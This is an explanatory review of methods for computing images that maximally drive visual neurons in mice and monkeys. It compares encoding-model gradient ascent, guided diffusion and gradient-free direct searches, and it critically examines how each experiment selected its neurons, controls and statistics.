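
*Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* uses a method of this kind called NeuroGen. Its generator, BigGAN, takes one of 1,000 class labels, such as a dog breed, and a list of random numbers that vary the picture within that class. The researchers first generated 100 images for each class, ran all 100,000 through the encoding model and picked the classes with the best average result. Then they optimised the random numbers within those classes. Because the classes are chosen first, the optimiser doesn't have to move gradually from one kind of object to another, but the final image almost always shows an object from one of the 1,000 classes.

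Researchers can search a generator's codes without using gradients. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* reports using an evolutionary algorithm to search for images that should engage the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. The algorithm tries out codes, keeps those with the highest predicted responses and varies them. Some searches on living neurons work in much the same way, but with measured responses.

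#### Diffusion models guided by the encoding model

A *diffusion model* is a network trained to estimate the noise in a noisy image. It generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little in each of many steps. *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues, 2023) used an encoding model of monkey V4 to steer these steps.

At step $t$, the noisy image $x_t$ is a mixture of a clean image $x_0$ and noise $\varepsilon$:

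$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ sets the share of the clean image. The diffusion model supplies an estimate of the noise, $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$. Solving the equation for $x_0$ then gives an estimate of the clean image:

$$\bar x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The encoding model predicts the neuron's response to this estimate, and its gradient corrects the noise that the procedure is about to remove:

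$$\tilde\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \lambda\,\nabla_{x_t} \hat f(\bar x_0)$$

Removing $\tilde\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon_\theta$ moves the image towards both natural images and a higher predicted response. The estimate $\bar x_0$ is needed because the encoding model was trained only on clean photographs. Experimenters would have to show the animals noisy images to fit an encoding model that works directly on them.

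The constant $\lambda$, the *energy scale*, balances the two influences. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues scaled the gradient to length 1 and tried values of $\lambda$ between 1 and 10. Small values gave naturalistic pictures, and larger ones gave higher predicted responses. Changing $\lambda$ therefore lets the same method produce either an MEI or a natural-looking image that drives the neuron less strongly.

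The group compared guided diffusion with ordinary gradient ascent using two designs of encoding model. The *Gaussian model* takes its features from an object-recognition network and reads them out at one learned position for each neuron. The *attention model* learns its features from the V4 recordings, and its readout can shift to a different position for each image. For 90 neurons, the group computed images with one set of five models and scored them with another set not used in the optimisation. The table shows the average predicted responses.

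| Model that scored the images | Model that produced the images | Gradient ascent | Guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Gaussian | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| Gaussian | Attention | 4.42 | 5.50 |
| Attention | Attention | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Attention | Gaussian | 5.51 | 6.53 |

Guided diffusion scored higher in every row, although the small difference in the top row was not statistically significant. When images made with one design were tested on the other, the gain was between 19% and 24%, which suggests that the prior kept out some of the patterns that excite only one kind of model. It kept out only some of them, since the attention model's diffusion images scored less than half as high on the Gaussian model as images from its own design. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in what the two designs predict the neurons prefer, which no image prior could remove.

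All of these scores come from models, but there is some reason to trust scores from a second model design. An earlier experiment had measured the real responses of a subset of the neurons to 48 MEIs computed with the Gaussian model, and the attention model predicted those responses better than the Gaussian model did.

The method is also faster than gradient ascent, taking 46 seconds per image on one graphics card compared with 219. In a closed loop, a shorter wait leaves less time for the recording or the neuron's preferences to drift.

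BrainDiVE, a method for human brain scans, also steers the denoising steps with the gradient of an encoding model. *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025) applied it with a newer encoding model, generated 200 images for each group of brain regions and displayed the five with the highest predicted responses. *NeuroVolve* instead searches for an *embedding*, a compact description of an image from which its encoding model predicts responses directly. After the search, a diffusion model turns the embedding into a picture, which may not match the embedding exactly. *NEvo* (2026) extends synthesis from still images to video.

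#### One best image or many good ones

Even with a good prior, the single best image may be untypical of the images that drive a unit. Pure noise gives a simple example. If every pixel varies independently around grey, the most probable image is uniform grey, yet practically no sample looks like that. Zhou and colleagues argue that a maximum found by activation maximisation can be unrepresentative for the same reason, and they propose drawing many images from

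$$q_\beta(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the distribution of natural images and $\beta$ sets how strongly the activation counts. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to $p$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

Suppose that 90% of natural images give a feature an activation of 0, 9% an activation of 1 and 1% an activation of 3. With $\beta = 1$, these groups make up 67%, 18% and 15% of the samples. With $\beta = 2$, they make up 16%, 12% and 72%, and as $\beta$ grows further the samples concentrate on the strongest images. A researcher can raise $\beta$ gradually and see how the samples change, whereas a search for the maximum shows only the end point.

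Zhou and colleagues sample images with a diffusion model and, like Pierzchlewicz and colleagues, take the gradient at the estimated clean image. They tested the method on 100 sparse-autoencoder features of the vision network DINOv3. Four people rated how clearly the images in each set shared a theme, from 1 to 4. The average was 2.92 for the new method and 1.92 for a form of regularised activation maximisation, though both sets of images activated the features nearly equally. People found the new method's images easier to interpret, but the ratings do not test whether their interpretations are correct. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural patterns that the network responds to.

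Pierzchlewicz and colleagues warn that priors can hide a model's biases. If an encoding model responds strongly to some meaningless texture, gradient ascent will probably produce that texture and expose the fault, while a diffusion prior will replace it with something plausible. A prior is therefore more helpful for choosing images to show an animal than for checking the model. Researchers can also use guided generation to look for faults. In *DiG IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2024) generate images on which two classifiers disagree as much as possible, and the same objective could reveal where two encoding models of one neuron make different predictions.

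### Why adversarially trained networks give more usable gradients

A different remedy is to change the model whose gradient the optimiser follows. Ordinary image classifiers are vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, images with small alterations, often invisible to people, that change the classifier's answer. An attacker finds such an alteration by following the gradient, much as a neuroscientist finds an MEI. *Adversarial training* counters this by computing a damaging alteration for each training image and teaching the network to give the right answer anyway:

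$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(\hat f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the right answer, $L$ measures the error, $\delta$ is the alteration and $\epsilon$ limits its size.

The toy model shows why this could help. An alteration of length $\epsilon$ can change a linear model's prediction by at most $\epsilon\|\hat w\|$, so adversarial training acts like a penalty on large weights. If the third input is always zero in the training data, the weights $(3, 4, 0)$ and $(3, 4, 2)$ fit the data equally well, and adversarial training removes the spurious 2. It also shrinks the correct weights somewhat, which is a drawback if the unit really is sensitive to small changes.

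*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) explains that changing an image to raise an ordinary network's score for some class usually yields a grainy version of the original, while the same procedure with an adversarially trained network yields an image that resembles the class. Researchers call the gradients of such networks *perceptually aligned*. Kaur and colleagues also found these gradients in classifiers made robust by a different method, which combines a network's predictions over many noisy copies of an image. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) describes how other researchers used a single robust classifier to generate images, fill in missing parts and turn sketches into pictures, without a separate generator.

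The explanation is less settled for deep networks than for the linear example. The same paper reports that training against a weak attacker produced aligned gradients but little or no robustness, and it calls the principles connecting the two unclear. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients and found that this made them more robust. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) proposes that the relevant property is robustness to changes that lead away from the set of natural images. This would fit the toy model, in which the harmful weight belongs to an input that natural images never use.

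Neuroscientists can benefit from borrowing features from a robust network. The Gaussian model in the table uses features from an adversarially trained ResNet50. Guided diffusion raised the score of the attention model's images by 39% over gradient ascent, but it barely improved the Gaussian model's images when they were tested on that model's own design. A plausible explanation is that the robust features already supplied gradients good enough to work without a prior. However, the two models also differ in their readouts and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of robustness. Adversarial training also covered only the borrowed features. The weights that connect them to each V4 neuron were fitted to the recordings in the ordinary way, and can still contain errors for an optimiser to exploit.

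## Do the computed images drive real neurons?

In most of the neurons and recording sites that experimenters have tested, the computed image produced a stronger response than the comparison images. How strong this evidence is depends on how they chose the neurons and the comparison images.

### Tests in mouse visual cortex

Walker and colleagues recorded more than 2,000 neurons in each of five mice, computed most exciting inputs (MEIs) for 150 neurons per mouse, and showed the images to the same mice on later days. Each MEI appeared 20 times in a session, in random order among the other images. To confirm that they were recording the same cells, they checked that each cell responded the same way to a set of repeated photographs on different days.

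A strong response to the MEI would prove little by itself, because the neuron might respond just as strongly to many other pictures. The group therefore prepared several comparison images for each neuron. One was its linear receptive field, the best image according to a version of the network without the nonlinear steps. Another was a Gabor pattern, a patch of parallel stripes that fades out towards its edges, which is the textbook description of what a V1 neuron prefers. The group chose the Gabor with the highest predicted response from a fine grid of positions, sizes, orientations and stripe widths. The third was the photograph with the highest predicted response among the 5,000 that they had cropped to the outline of the neuron's MEI, and the fourth was the same photograph uncropped. The MEIs, linear receptive fields, Gabors and cropped photographs all had the same mean brightness and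 contrast.

| Comparison image | Neurons tested | MEI gave the higher average response | Significantly higher | Significantly lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 750, in five mice | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150, in one mouse | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best cropped photograph | 150, in the same mouse | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 150, in the same mouse | 102 | 62 | 11 |

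Many of the differences in single neurons were not statistically significant, and noise is probably part of the reason. Suppose that a neuron fires 12 impulses on average for its MEI and 10 for the comparison image, with the variability of a Poisson process. After 20 presentations of each, the difference of 2 has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{12}{20} + \frac{10}{20}} \approx 1.05$$

A test at the usual 5% level would detect this real advantage only about half the time. If MEIs and linear receptive fields were equally effective in all 750 neurons, about 19 neurons would show a significant difference in each direction by chance. The ten neurons that responded significantly more strongly to the linear receptive field are therefore no evidence of real exceptions, while the 228 that responded significantly more strongly to the MEI are far more than chance would produce.

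The MEIs had less of an advantage over the photographs. Chance would produce about four significant results in favour of the cropped photograph, but there were 11. So the photograph was probably a better stimulus than the MEI for a few neurons.

Even this control could have been stronger. The photographs were selected using the model's predictions, so the selection would have missed any whose effect the model underestimated, and a collection of only 5,000 probably doesn't include the most effective photographs. The uncropped photograph is a less clean comparison, because it differs from the MEI in size as well as content, and the part that cropping would remove can raise or lower the neuron's response.

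Many of the MEIs contained sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, and did not look like Gabor patterns. The best cropped photographs often closely resembled the MEIs, so these patterns are apparently common in natural scenes and not just by-products of the optimisation.

Walker and colleagues also tested whether an MEI is simply a better estimate of the neuron's linear receptive field. They used each MEI as a linear filter to predict the neuron's responses to the 100 test photographs. The linear receptive field predicted the responses better, although the MEI drove the neuron more strongly. That could not happen in a linear neuron, where the best filter and the best stimulus are the same image. The MEI's advantage must therefore come from the nonlinear part of the neuron's response.

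The images were also specific to their targets. Each neuron was tested with the MEIs of all 150 neurons and typically responded to only a few of them. The model's predictions for these 150 images correlated with the recorded responses at 0.68 on average. But when a neuron responds to only a few images, the correlation depends mainly on whether the model identifies those few, so it is weak evidence of how well the model predicts the strength of the response.

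### How the choice of neurons affects the result

The 750 neurons were highly selected. In each mouse, the group started with the half of the neurons that responded most consistently to repeated photographs, and dropped cells near the edge of the microscope's view, which might be missing on another day. They kept a neuron only if it ranked in the top 30% for accuracy under both the deep network and the linear version. They then thinned out close neighbours to avoid counting one cell twice, which left 206 to 346 neurons per mouse. From these they took the 150 for which the deep network improved most on the linear one.

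This last step favours the MEI in the comparison with the linear receptive field. If both models predict a neuron equally well, the neuron is probably close to linear, and the two images should be nearly the same. Ranking by the deep network's improvement makes such neurons less likely to be selected. The effect was probably strongest in the fifth mouse, where the group could choose 150 neurons from 346. All the results for Gabors and photographs also came from this mouse.

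Requiring the linear model to predict well, by contrast, made the comparison fairer to the linear receptive field. It excluded the most nonlinear neurons, including complex cells, whose linear estimates are often little more than a blur. An MEI could easily have driven those neurons more strongly than a blur would.

The group chose the neurons from the first day's recordings and measured their responses to MEIs on later days, so the selection could not favour neurons that happened to respond well to their MEIs. The measurements are sound for the neurons in the sample, but these were less than 7.5% of the recorded neurons in each mouse. The method would probably succeed less often in randomly chosen neurons, because a poor model gives the optimiser a poor gradient and a neuron that responds unreliably makes even a real success hard to detect.

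### Driving monkey V4 beyond its natural range

Bashivan and colleagues compared each V4 site's response to the computed images with its strongest response to any natural image in the experiment. In three macaques, the computed images drove 40 of 59 sites beyond this maximum, with a median gain of 39%. These figures, and those below from the same experiment, come from the group's draft of the paper. The published abstract in *Science* gives the main results without numbers.

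Measurement noise usually makes the natural maximum a little too high, and so harder to beat, because an image is more likely to rank first when noise has raised its measured response. But the maximum also depends on how many natural images the experimenters show, and a larger collection would probably have raised it. The 39% gain is over the best image in the experiment, and the gain over the best photograph that exists could be smaller.

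The group also tried to drive one site while keeping the other recorded sites quiet, using the softmax score as the objective. The computed images improved on natural images by a median of 57%, and the improvement was significant in 25 of 33 tests. If two sites have separate receptive fields, an experimenter can largely isolate the target by placing a pattern where only the target responds. If the receptive fields overlap, the image has to contain features that excite the target much more than its neighbours. The median improvement for sites with overlapping fields was 40%, so the method did not depend on location alone.

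Many of the other sites still responded to the images, so control was incomplete. This fits the softmax score, which can improve substantially while the other sites remain active. Bashivan and colleagues expect more accurate models to give more accurate control. That seems likely, but the brain may also limit control. If two sites respond to nearly the same features in the same place, no image can activate one without the other, however accurate the model is.

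### Accuracy on the computed images

If a computed image drives a neuron more strongly than a control image does, the model has ranked the two images correctly. Predicting the neuron's responses to computed images in general is a harder test. The model is likely to overestimate these responses, because the optimiser selects images with high predicted responses.

Bashivan and colleagues' model explained 89% of the explainable variance on natural images and 54% on synthetic images, which were far from its training data. An experimenter could therefore use the model to find images that drive a site, but should be careful with its predictions of how strongly the site will respond.

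The size of the drop is hard to interpret, because explained variance depends on how much the responses vary as well as on how large the errors are:

$$\text{explained share} = 1 - \frac{\text{error variance}}{\text{explainable variance}}$$

Suppose the responses to natural images have an explainable variance of 9 and the model's errors have a variance of 1. The model then explains 89% of the explainable variance. If the responses to synthetic images had an explainable variance of only 2.2, the same error variance would lower the score to about 54%. If the synthetic images instead produced a wider range of responses, with an explainable variance of 18, a score of 54% would mean an error variance of about 8.3. The model's errors may well have grown, since many of the synthetic images drove sites beyond their natural range, but the size of the increase can't be calculated from the two percentages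 alone.

One remedy is to add the computed images and the measured responses to the training data and fit the model again. Cowley (2023) built a model of macaque V4 this way, alternating between recording and training. Walker and colleagues ran their loop only once, and suggest using further passes to test images close to the MEI. Images used for training can no longer be used to test the model, so each pass needs new test images.

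Bashivan and colleagues point out that they could test only images that their method could generate. More tests of the same kind would not remove this limitation, because the method searches for images to which the model predicts a strong response. Recordings can show when such a prediction is too high. But if the model predicts a weak response to an image that actually drives the neuron strongly, the search never generates that image and the error goes undetected.

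For example, Walker and colleagues fitted their model to grey photographs, so it could not learn that a neuron prefers a certain colour, and its MEIs would contain no colour. Even if all 150 MEIs in a mouse had driven their neurons more strongly than the controls did, coloured images could have driven them more strongly still. Experimenters can look for such errors by showing images that the model predicts will drive the neuron weakly or moderately, or by using the neuron's responses to guide the search for images.

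### Single neurons in monkey V4

Bashivan and colleagues recorded from sites that probably combined the impulses of several neurons, so the complex textures in their computed images could have been mixtures of the individual neurons' simpler preferences. In *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026) tested the method on single neurons. They lowered a thin probe with 32 recording contacts into V4 and told neurons apart by the shape of their impulses.

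A probe of this kind cannot follow the same neurons for days, so the whole loop had to fit into one day. The monkey looked at about 9,000 greyscale photographs. While the recording continued, the group worked out which neuron each impulse came from, fitted the models, chose the six neurons the models predicted best, and computed their MEIs. The monkey then saw the MEIs alongside the comparison images.

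For each neuron, the group cropped 5,000 photographs in ten ways, to match the size, position and contrast of ten MEIs of that neuron. From these 50,000 candidates, the group chose the seven photographs with the highest predicted responses as comparison images. These controls are stronger than those in the mouse experiment, though choosing them again depended on the model's ranking.

The MEIs drove their neurons significantly harder than these photographs did, across 55 neurons from 24 sessions in one monkey. The statistical test appears to compare the MEI with the seven photographs together, which is easier to pass than a comparison with the best of the seven. The neurons also responded more strongly to their own MEIs than to MEIs computed for other neurons. Computed images often have dense, high-contrast structure that might excite almost any V4 neuron, but that alone would have made another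 neuron's MEI work about as well.

Willeke and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on the new images. The model's predictions correlated with the average responses at 0.61, both for ordinary test photographs and for the images in the second part of the experiment. The test differed from the one that showed a drop from 89% to 54%, which may partly explain the better result. The second part used one MEI and seven photographs for each of six neurons, so only one in eight of its images was synthetic. The result therefore does not show that the model's predictions were as accurate for MEIs alone as for photographs. The correlation is also unaffected by errors of scale, and the group noticed that predicted and recorded firing rates sometimes differed in overall size, probably because some neurons' firing rates drifted during the day. The model's adversarially trained features may also have contributed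 to the better result.

The group also drew conclusions about V4 from a much larger set of MEIs, computed for 889 neurons in two monkeys. They found that neurons along the same path of the probe tended to have similar MEIs. In a test, 25 people correctly picked out the set of images from a single recording session 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These conclusions rely on MEIs computed for any neuron with a prediction score above 0.3, while the 55 neurons in the closed loop averaged 0.61. Success in those 55 makes the larger set more credible, but it does not show how many of the MEIs for the less predictable neurons would have worked.

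Reviewers of Willeke and colleagues' paper noted that the closed-loop sample was small and that the group had used only one kind of network, ResNet-50, so the images might reflect this network's design more than the neurons' preferences. The recordings partly address the concern about the network, because images that reflected only ResNet-50's design would not be expected to drive real neurons more strongly than matched photographs. The network could still influence which of several effective images the search finds, and this could affect the resemblance the group observed between its V4 images and those computed for units of artificial networks. In its assessment, the journal *eLife* calls the evidence generally solid but asks for more controls on how the results depend on the choice of model.

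Other groups have run similar loops in mice. Willeke and colleagues cite successful tests in the retina as well as in visual cortex. Failures of whole experiments are harder to count because they may never be published.

### What a convincing test requires

Experimenters first have to establish that the computed image reaches the neuron it was meant for. Willeke and colleagues matched 82 neurons between the two parts of the experiment by the shape of their impulses. They then compared each neuron's responses to the same 75 photographs in both parts, and for 27 of the 82 the correlation was below the required 0.5. Such a check should use photographs, not MEIs, because dropping neurons that responded weakly to their MEIs would remove the cases that count against the method.

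Testing an image on the same day as the recording reduces the risk of losing the neuron, but it doesn't show whether the image would still drive the neuron a day later. Walker and colleagues showed their images on later days, and also found that MEIs computed from different days' recordings had stable shapes. Together, these results are better evidence of a lasting preference than a single day's test.

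Comparison images need the same brightness and contrast as the MEI, and preferably the same size and position. Otherwise the neuron could respond more strongly to the MEI just because it has higher contrast.

A matched control can still be weak. Most photographs hardly excite a given neuron, so almost any sensible image will beat one chosen at random. The best photograph from a large collection is a much stronger control, and it is stronger still if the experimenter includes photographs that produced strong responses in the actual recordings. Those photographs are included however the model ranks them, so errors in its ranking cannot weaken the control by leaving them out. Other neurons' MEIs are also useful controls, since they share the general look of computed images but were computed for different neurons.

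Experimenters should also use one set of presentations to choose the best image and another to measure its effect. If ten computed images are equally effective and their measured averages scatter by 10%, the highest average will be about 15% too high from noise alone. Choosing the image on half of the presentations and measuring it on the other half removes this bias. The same applies to a control photograph chosen for its strong recorded response. If it is chosen and scored on the same presentations, it will look more effective than it is, and the MEI's advantage will look too small.

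To learn how widely the method works, experimenters also need to test neurons that the model predicts poorly. Suppose a model predicts 10% of neurons well, and MEIs succeed in 80% of those and 30% of the others. A test on the well-predicted neurons alone gives a success rate of 80%, but the rate across all neurons is 35%. A random sample of neurons would give the overall rate. If recording time is short, the experimenter could test some neurons at each level of prediction accuracy and report the success rate for each level.

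Finally, studies should compare the predicted size of the effect with the observed size. Suppose a model predicts that an MEI will evoke twice the response that the best photograph does, but the actual response is only 10% higher. With enough presentations, this difference would be statistically significant and the MEI would be counted as a success, even though the model overestimated the gain tenfold.

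The mouse model's predictions were less extreme. On average, only about two of the 5,000 cropped photographs per neuron had predicted responses above three quarters of the MEI's. If most neurons were close to that average, the model predicted that the MEI would beat the best photograph by at most about a third. With an advantage that small, many real successes could miss statistical significance after 20 presentations, which may explain why only 52 of the 114 wins over cropped photographs were significant. A more informative test would compare the predicted and observed gain in each neuron. Because firing rates drift, it would be safer to measure both gains relative to reference photographs that the animal sees in the same session.

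## Is a fitted model needed, or can the search run on the neuron itself?

A computer can search for an image that drives a neuron without a model of that neuron. It shows images to the animal, scores each one by the neuron's response, and uses the scores to choose the next images. This avoids errors from a fitted model, but every score requires showing the animal an image, which is why Walker and colleagues considered the method impractical. Searching the codes of a generator network is easier than searching individual pixels, because almost any code produces an image with edges, shapes and textures.

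### One generation of the search

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, ran the search directly on neurons in macaques. Their generator, which others had trained on more than a million photographs, turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a colour image. A *genetic algorithm* treats the numbers in a code as genes. In each round, called a generation, it breeds new codes from the ones that scored well.

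The first generation consists of 40 codes that produce random grey textures. The monkey looks at a fixed spot while each image appears for a tenth of a second, followed by a slightly longer blank. Each image's score is the neuron's firing rate between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the image appears, minus its background rate. Each image appears only once per generation, so the scores are noisy.

The computer then works out how many standard deviations each score lies above or below the generation's average. It uses this number, $z_i$, to set the probability that code $i$ becomes a parent:

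$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/2}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/2}}$$

A code that scored two standard deviations above average is about 2.7 times as likely to become a parent as an average code. This mild preference helps when a high score may be due to luck.

The ten best codes carry over unchanged. Each of the other 30 is a child of two parents and takes about three quarters of its numbers from one parent and the rest from the other. Each of the child's 4,096 numbers then has a one in four chance of a random change. The generator turns the new codes into images, and the cycle starts again. The ten surviving images also appear again, so one that scored well by luck will probably lose its place.

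The algorithm needs no gradient. It only has to learn which codes work better than others, so 40 presentations per generation are enough. Ponce and colleagues ran up to 250 generations in one to three hours, or at most 10,000 presentations of synthetic images, mixed with as many presentations of reference images.

### Results in monkeys

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 searches in the inferotemporal cortex (IT) of six monkeys, and the response to the synthetic images rose significantly in 45 of the searches. The average gain ranged from 25 to 84 impulses per second across animals. Responses to the reference images changed much less and often fell slightly, so the neurons had not simply become more excitable.

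The group also compared each site's strongest response to any synthetic image with its strongest response to any reference image. The two differed significantly in 25 of the 46 searches, and in 24 of those the synthetic image produced the stronger response. One site responded slightly more strongly to photographs of a staff member in a protective mask and gown than to its synthetic images.

A high score during the search could be partly luck, so two days after one search, the group showed the same neuron the best image from each of the 210 generations along with 2,550 natural images, repeating each 10 to 12 times. The images from late generations produced the strongest responses. Repeated searches on this neuron gave similar but not identical pictures, each with a brown object topped by a pink or brown patch with dark spots. Among the natural images, the neuron responded best to the faces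 and torsos of monkeys.

In V1 the group could check the result against each site's preferred orientation, which they measured with gratings. They compared this preference with the orientations in the part of the synthetic image that covered the receptive field. The two profiles correlated at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.01 after shuffling, across six searches in one monkey.

Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, ran 252 searches in two other monkeys with a different optimiser, CMA-ES. CMA-ES keeps an average code and draws new codes at random around it. After each generation, it moves the average towards the codes that scored best and widens the random spread along directions that have led to higher scores. The table gives the results for each monkey.

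| Area | Searches | Final images beat the first generation | Final images beat the reference images | Generations to reach half the maximum response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1/V2 | 29 and 35 | 97% and 91% | 97% and 89% | 10.5 and 12.0 |
| V4 | 28 and 30 | 86% and 93% | 79% and 67% | 13.7 and 14.6 |
| IT | 70 and 60 | 71% and 83% | 61% and 55% | 17.5 and 16.4 |

The search takes longer and fails more often further along the visual pathway. Rose and colleagues attribute the longer searches to neurons in later areas having more specific preferences. The reference images are a fairly demanding comparison because the group had chosen them to drive the site well.

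### Tests on artificial units

Xiao and Kreiman tested the search procedure, which they call XDream, on artificial units, where they could compare its final image with the best of their 1.4 million photographs. They gave XDream 10,000 presentations per unit and no information about the network's weights.

The search was tested on 100 units in each of four layers of seven networks. In 26 of the 28 layers, the synthetic images activated the units significantly more than the best photograph did. The exceptions were the early layers of two networks from the Inception family. The search also worked on a network trained on scenes, although the generator had learned from photographs of objects. Starting from different random codes produced different images with similar activations.

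Artificial units, unlike neurons, give the same response every time, so Xiao and Kreiman added noise. They treated the activation as the average rate of a Poisson process and gave the optimiser a single random count drawn from it. If a good image produces 20 impulses on average, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$. At this noise level, the genetic algorithm still beat the best of 10,000 random photographs in four of the five layers tested, but it beat the best of the whole collection in only two. When a good image produced five impulses, two sets of responses to the same images correlated at 0.08. Even then, the search beat the best photograph for around half the units in every layer tested except the last.

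The best choice of optimiser depends on how noisy the responses are. With exact responses, two alternatives did better than the genetic algorithm on the deeper layers. With noisy responses, the alternative that estimated a gradient from small changes to the code often failed to find a good image, probably because such changes alter the response by less than the noise. On noisy units, the genetic algorithm did about as well as both alternatives or better.

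A session that ends early may still succeed. For the goldfish unit, activation levelled off after about 300 of the 500 generations, or 6,000 presentations. The search may be harder with real neurons than with these simulated ones, because real neurons can adapt or drift while it runs.

### How much the generator decides

A search can only find images that its generator can produce. Wang and Ponce measured the effect of this limit with their paired searches. One search used DeePSim, a texture generator of the kind used in the experiments above, and the other used BigGAN, an object generator with a code of 256 numbers. Each search had its own copy of CMA-ES. The images from both searches appeared in random order, so changes in the monkey's alertness or in the recording affected both alike. Most recorded sites combined signals from several neurons.

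| Area | Sessions | Successful searches with DeePSim | Successful searches with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| V4 | 38 | 37 | 20 |
| Posterior IT | 106 | 67 | 65 |

A search counted as successful if the response rose significantly above its level in the first two generations. In V1, success depended on the generator. BigGAN produces a whole object for almost any code, so it is poorly suited to isolating the small patterns that V1 neurons respond to. An experimenter who used only BigGAN might have concluded that the search method does not work in V1.

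In V4, the generator affected the strength of the final response. Where both searches succeeded, the final DeePSim images evoked on average 90% of the session's maximum response, and the BigGAN images evoked 78%. In posterior IT, both evoked 82%, but BigGAN took about 18 generations to achieve 80% of the gain, compared with 22 for DeePSim.

The generator still determined what the final pictures looked like in posterior IT. To test whether a site's two pictures had anything in common, Wang and Ponce estimated which local image features predicted the site's response in each search. The median correlation between estimates from the two searches was 0.13 for the same site and 0.004 for different sites. The similarity between whole images, measured separately, was 0.414 for the same site and 0.397 for different sites. Both differences are statistically significant but small. They support the view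 that a site responds to some local detail common to both pictures, and suggest that much of the rest of each picture comes from the generator.

Although the average responses in posterior IT were similar, DeePSim images produced stronger firing from 50 to 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and BigGAN images produced stronger firing from 110 milliseconds onwards. A site may therefore respond to different aspects of the two pictures at different times.

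BigGAN and DeePSim differ in architecture, training and whether they tend to produce objects or textures, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences. Tests on artificial units are also a poor guide to which generator suits a brain area. In the networks that Wang and Ponce tested, DeePSim images produced higher activations in every layer, including the final object-classification layer, but they had no such advantage in posterior IT.

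### Both methods on the same neurons

Ponce and colleagues directly compared the two approaches at two sites in one monkey. In four sessions, they ran the genetic algorithm while also recording responses to natural images. They used these natural-image responses to fit an encoding model for each site, a linear map from a late layer of AlexNet. They then generated images from the model by gradient ascent, both on the pixels and on the generator's codes. In a fifth session, they showed the evolved images, the model's images and a selection of natural images to the same sites, 25 to 36 times each.

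The evolved images drove the sites significantly more strongly than the model's images did, even when the model-based search also used a generator, so the generator alone does not explain the advantage. The later measurements also rule out lucky scores during the search as an explanation.

The model predicted responses to natural images reasonably well, but it overestimated responses to the synthetic images computed from it, as expected, and underestimated responses to the evolved ones. The second error is hard to detect in model-based experiments.

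The comparison does not show that direct search beats model-based search in general. The model was simpler than the ones in the closed-loop experiments on V4 and had neither a spatial mask nor adversarially trained features. With a better model, model-based search might have come closer to direct search or beaten it. Two sites are also too few to estimate how often either method would do better.

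### Choosing between the methods

The number of units makes the biggest difference to recording time. Each neuron needs its own direct search, but showing the photographs to fit a model takes the same time whether the experimenter goes on to drive one neuron or hundreds. In V4, successful DeePSim searches took about 14 generations to reach 80% of their gain, which is fewer than 600 presentations at 25 to 40 images per generation. Willeke and colleagues showed about 9,000 photographs to fit their models and then tested six neurons per session. At the DeePSim rate, six direct searches would have needed at most about 3,400 presentations, but 150 would have needed up to 86,000.

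A direct search can pursue only one objective at a time, although that objective may involve many units. Ponce and colleagues also maximised the average response of all the sites on an electrode array. In the three monkeys, responses rose at 61%, 93% and 99.5% of the sites. Xiao and Kreiman point out that the score being maximised could be anything the computer can calculate in real time, such as how closely the activity matches a chosen pattern. But each new objective requires another search on the animal, while a fitted model can be reused with only more computation.

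Direct search replaces the model's errors with measurement noise, which is easier to deal with. If a neuron responded strongly to an image by chance, showing the image again several times will bring the average down, whereas rerunning a model will only repeat its error. Direct search is therefore the better choice for a few sites that the experimenter can keep recording from for an hour or so, especially in an area where models predict poorly.

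A direct search depends more heavily on its generator than a model-based search does. Model-based searches can also use generators, but the gradient lets them work directly on pixels and so find patterns that no available generator produces. Ideally, a direct search should use more than one generator, as Wang and Ponce recommend. Even a suitable generator can introduce artifacts. Ponce and colleagues noticed a patch of the same shape in the same place in some of their images, and traced it to a known fault in the generator.

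A model also remains useful after the recording has ended. *Letting the neural code speak* tests verbal hypotheses about what monkey neurons respond to. A text-to-image program turned each hypothesis into new pictures, and the digital twin predicted the neuron's responses to them. In both V1 and V4, the predicted responses were higher than those to random images. With direct search, the experimenter would have had to show the pictures to the monkey. If the animal is no longer available, as with the MICrONS mouse, a model is the only option.

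Ponce and colleagues looked for natural images whose AlexNet features resembled those of an image evolved by direct search. Neurons responded more strongly to close matches than to distant ones. A direct search also produces thousands of images with measured responses, but these cluster along one path through the generator's codes, so a model fitted only to them would probably be unreliable elsewhere.

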